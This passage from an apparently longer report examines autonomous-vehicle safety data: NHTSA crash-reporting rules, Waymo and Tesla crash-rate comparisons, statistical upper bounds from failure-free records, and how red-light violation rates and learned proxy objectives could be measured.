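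Tesla's answers in the red-light investigation may also remain partly secret. NHTSA's rules let a manufacturer request confidential treatment for business information and file a redacted version for the public. Manufacturers can have legitimate reasons to ask, since detailed logs can show competitors how a system works. But outside researchers would need the perceived signal state, the planned path and the software version to rule out explanations.

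The causes of the rolling stop and Waymo's first group of school-bus violations can be identified with some confidence because each company described them in a recall report. Perception failures very likely caused the glare and fog crashes. The red-light, wrong-way and school-zone cases have no public explanation, though several could involve a proxy objective.

Waymo and Tesla could explain their recalls by pointing to a feature engineers had designed, whereas a proxy objective is a pattern in a network's behaviour that someone has to look for with controlled tests. Violations caused by written rules are therefore more likely to receive a public explanation than violations caused by something the model learned, so these recalls do not show that proxy objectives are rare.

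## How often it happens on the road

Recalls and investigations can establish that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs. Calculating a rate requires a complete count of a clearly defined event and a count of the opportunities for it, called exposure. For running red lights, the exposure would be the number of red lights the cars reached while the system was driving. Public fleet data cover crashes and miles instead.

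### Complaints divided by cars

By December 2025, NHTSA's investigation of FSD included 62 complaints, or one for every 46,000 cars covered. This isn't a failure rate, because a violation becomes a complaint only if the driver notices it, blames the system and writes to the regulator. The count of cars also includes those whose owners rarely or never switch FSD on.

If drivers report one violation in 100 and a third of the cars use FSD, there would have been 6,200 violations among about 960,000 cars, or one for every 155 cars. Even this figure does not give the risk at a junction, because the number of red lights a car meets under FSD may vary from ten a year to thousands.

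### What companies have to report

The main US record of these crashes comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*. It covers automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision, and Level 2 driver assistance such as FSD, which a human must supervise. This version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation.

A crash falls under the order if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Companies report other crashes of automated driving systems monthly, as NHTSA explains. They don't have to file monthly reports for driver assistance systems, so the FSD records leave out many minor crashes. Neither set of records includes cases where a car runs a red light without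 hitting anything.

The order exists to help NHTSA find defects, and its data are poorly suited to calculating crash rates. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive. NHTSA also acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa.

Companies can also withhold some of the most useful details. According to the US law firm Buchalter (2023), an earlier version of the order let them keep confidential the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld the written accounts of four crashes from September 2026 involving test versions of its Cybercab robotaxi, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

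*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, identifies five robotaxi crashes in which a remote human operator was driving. Tesla had reported its system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two of them, only the written account in the crash report mentioned the remote operator, so anyone counting from the standard fields would have blamed the driving model.

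### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, which the order doesn't require. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties and on similar roads, and adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

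| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The human figure for any injury includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction, it would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

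The results have changed little as the mileage has grown. In a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. A later peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general result. The institute removed hundreds of duplicates from the federal crash records for 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would typically have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

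The results for individual cities depend heavily on which crashes are counted.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The two analyses also cover different periods, and IIHS had data on few crashes in Austin. Across all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

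The main dispute is over the comparison group, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The results therefore show that Waymo improves on current traffic, but not that it drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Waymo also hasn't been able to adjust for time of day.

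### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles driven with FSD, based on 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. A major collision sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window.

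Tesla's *Article 39* gives a more detailed comparison for January to October 2025 in North America. The comparison group is people driving Teslas manually, with features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Busy local road | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
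| Minor local road | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Pooling all roads exaggerates the difference, because motorways are the safest roads and make up 63% of FSD's miles but only 46% of the manual miles. The pooled rates are 0.20 major collisions per million miles for FSD and 0.51 for manual driving, a difference of 61%. If the manually driven cars had covered FSD's mix of roads, they would have had about 752 major collisions where FSD had 382, a difference of 49%.

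Matching the road type doesn't make the driving conditions equal. *Article 39* acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on. If they take over for awkward junctions or in heavy rain, the figures for manual driving include that harder driving.

Tesla has advertised a larger ratio, "7x fewer major collisions", based on an estimate of the US average. For that average, Tesla counts every vehicle in a crash if at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, so when two cars collide and only one is towed, both count. A Tesla in the same crash counts as a major collision only if its own restraints deploy. This mismatch favours Tesla, although unreported human crashes bias the comparison the other way. Safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, concludes that none of the advertised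 claims stands up to scrutiny. The comparison with manually driven Teslas avoids the mismatch in definitions and gives a ratio of about two.

The trend is also disputed. Motorhead reports that crashes with airbag deployment under Tesla's driver assistance rose by 186% off motorways and 160% on them from the first nine months of 2025 to the same period in 2026, and argues that they rose faster than miles driven. More driving off motorways explains little of this increase. Its share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42%, which would raise the overall collision rate by only about 7% at 2025 rates. But the crash counts also include Autopilot, so dividing them by FSD miles would not give a crash rate for FSD.

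### Errors that the driver corrects

All of these FSD figures describe the system and a human driver working together. Suppose a system would run one red light in 1,000 by itself, and the driver stops it 99 times out of 100. Together they run one light in 100,000. If an update makes the system ten times better but the driver, who now trusts it more, catches only 90 errors in 100, they still run one in 100,000. The crash records would not show that either had changed.

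This kind of inattention is a known risk. IIHS notes that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much. *Article 39* gives some contrary evidence, reporting a third as many fatigue events per motorway mile under FSD as in manual driving. But it also attributes FSD's collision record partly to drivers taking over when necessary, so the record doesn't measure how safely the system would drive alone.

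Records of interventions, also called disengagements, can reveal some of the hidden errors. Tesla's European route tests (Section 8) are the most useful example because they count opportunities for error as well as failures. The safety driver took over at 2.5% of traffic lights. Complaints suggest a far lower rate. FSD drove more than 700 million miles off motorways in North America in ten months of 2025. If it met one traffic light per mile, the 25 red-light reports that NHTSA had in October 2025 would amount to one for every 28 million lights.

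The true rate of red-light running by unsupervised FSD is probably far from both figures. Some interventions may have been unnecessary or concerned something other than a red light, such as a car that failed to move on green. Tesla also chose difficult routes and repeated them, so its narrow uncertainty range (2.3% to 2.7%) does not apply to other cities.

A falling intervention rate is hard to interpret because it can mean fewer errors or less attentive drivers. To tell which, engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done without each intervention and look for errors that the driver let pass.

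### Tesla's robotaxis in Texas

Driverless cars avoid this problem, but Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat. By mid-January 2026 they had been in 14 crashes, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) estimated that they had driven 800,000 miles and compared their crashes with two human benchmarks. Human drivers would have had about four crashes over that distance at Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or 1.6 at a rate of one crash every 500,000 miles. The second benchmark makes the robotaxis about eight times worse than human drivers.

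The second benchmark seems to count crashes instead of vehicles in crashes. Waymo gives national figures of 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash per 540,000 miles, but one vehicle in a crash per 304,000 miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Robotaxi figures count vehicles, so the per-vehicle rate is the right comparison, and it gives 2.6 expected crashes over 800,000 miles.

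Human drivers also don't report most minor bumps to the police. IIHS found that 22% of other companies' crashes were police-reportable. If the same share applied to the robotaxis' 14 crashes, about three would be police-reportable, close to the 2.6 expected. That share may not fit Tesla, partly because IIHS studied a period when the order required reports of even more trivial incidents. The safety monitors may also have prevented crashes. The early data therefore don't establish that the robotaxis were eight times worse than human drivers, or that they were as good.

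Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By 18 October the cars had driven 3.1 million miles without monitors, about 95% of them in Texas, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla reported no injuries or airbag deployments, and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's records up to September, including one that sent someone to hospital, which conflicts with Tesla's count of zero. The two counts may classify crashes differently, for example when a monitor was on board. AutoGuide notes that Tesla's total excludes miles driven with monitors. A single injury crash would not reverse the comparison with Tesla's estimate for human drivers. It matters more whether that estimate suits these cars, which keep to low-speed streets and have remote operators to help them.

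Most of the crashes were minor. Across all 43 robotaxi reports, including those with monitors, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour. The 24 driverless crashes amount to about one every 83,000 miles, based on the nearly 2 million miles that Motorhead gives up to September. Using the 3.1 million miles driven up to mid-October would give one every 130,000 miles, but that apparent improvement comes only from the crash count and the mileage having different end dates.

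### Why crash rates give only an upper limit

A crash report records what happened, but a missed pedestrian, a copied habit and a proxy objective could all result in the same entry. Crash data can therefore set only an upper limit on the harm from wrong objectives. If wrong objectives had caused every injury crash in Waymo's data, they would account for no more than 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The real figure must be far lower, because the count includes crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

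This limit is incomplete because Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid the car and falls. We can also infer little from the comparison about end-to-end models in general, because Waymo's system may not be a single network (Section 8). For FSD, the limit applies only to harm that drivers did not prevent by intervening.

Crash rates are even less informative about violations. Waymo reported no collisions from the software fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses, so those violations could have doubled without changing its crash comparison.

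### No failures in n trials

A perfect record also leaves room for failures. Suppose a car meets n red lights, each with the same probability p of being run, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that it runs none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a car stops correctly at 1,000 red lights, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a car that meets ten red lights a day would run about 11 a year. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the car would need to stop correctly at 3 million red lights without a failure.

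The same rule applies to miles.

| Record without an event | Amount | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to trams, Tesla's European tests | 1,181 tests | 1 in 394 |
| "Notable" robotaxi incidents, July 2026 | 380,000 miles | 7.9 per million miles |
| Collisions attributed to FSD, European test fleet | 993,940 miles | 3.0 per million miles |
| Robotaxi injuries as Tesla counts them, October 2026 | 3.1 million miles | 0.97 per million miles |

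The July figure comes from Tesla's head of AI, as reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). "Notable" has no standard meaning, and NHTSA's records include driverless crashes from May onwards. Even if "notable" meant injury crashes, Tesla's own estimate implies that human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 of them in 380,000 miles. They would have had none about a third of the time, so the record was weak evidence of safety.

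The European record has the same weakness. At their usual collision rates, ordinary Tesla drivers in Europe would be expected to have about one collision over the same mix of roads. In the same programme, Tesla's staff drove 1.95 million miles by hand, also without a collision. By October, the robotaxis had driven far enough for a count of zero to be informative, if the count is correct.

Software updates weaken all of these limits, because the rule assumes that p stays the same. Suppose a fleet encounters 300,000 red lights without an error, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000. If three software versions each handled a third of them, the limit for each version is 3 in 100,000. If a fourth version has encountered only 10,000 red lights without an error, its limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the pooled limit.

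Data from before an update are still useful if there is good reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour. That is hard to establish for a single network, because retraining can change everything at once. FSD's rate of major collisions on busy local roads fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025. Pooling the two years gives 0.43, which is too low for 2024 and too high for 2025. Updates can also make driving worse. A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so no number of safe miles before that release could have ruled it out.

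### Records that would permit an estimate

To estimate how often a driving system runs red lights, a company would need to report, for each software version,

rate = red lights run / red lights met

with the same definition of a violation for everyone. The definition matters: a difference in rules between two simulators accounted for most of the red-light violations recorded for the Tartu policy in Section 4.

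For supervised cars, the company would also have to count driver interventions at red lights and record the path the car was planning at the time. It could then separate interventions that prevented a violation, because the car planned to drive through the light, from those where the car was braking normally and had made no error.

Collecting enough data doesn't have to take long. Tesla had 739 robotaxis in Texas in October 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. If each met 50 red lights a day, the fleet would meet 300,000 in about eight days. Detecting every violation is harder, because a system that misreads a red light won't log the mistake. Human reviewers or roadside cameras would have to check a random sample of junctions.

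Even a reliable violation rate would count violations from every cause. To estimate the share due to wrong objectives, engineers could replay a random sample of violations without the suspected cue, as described in Section 8. Suppose a software version runs 40 of 2 million red lights, or 2 per 100,000. Engineers replay 20 of the 40, and in five of them the car detects the red light with and without the cue but stops only without it. They would estimate that this proxy objective causes a quarter of the violations, or 0.5 per 100,000 red lights. With only 20 replays, the share could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, which puts the rate between about 0.2 and 1 per 100,000.
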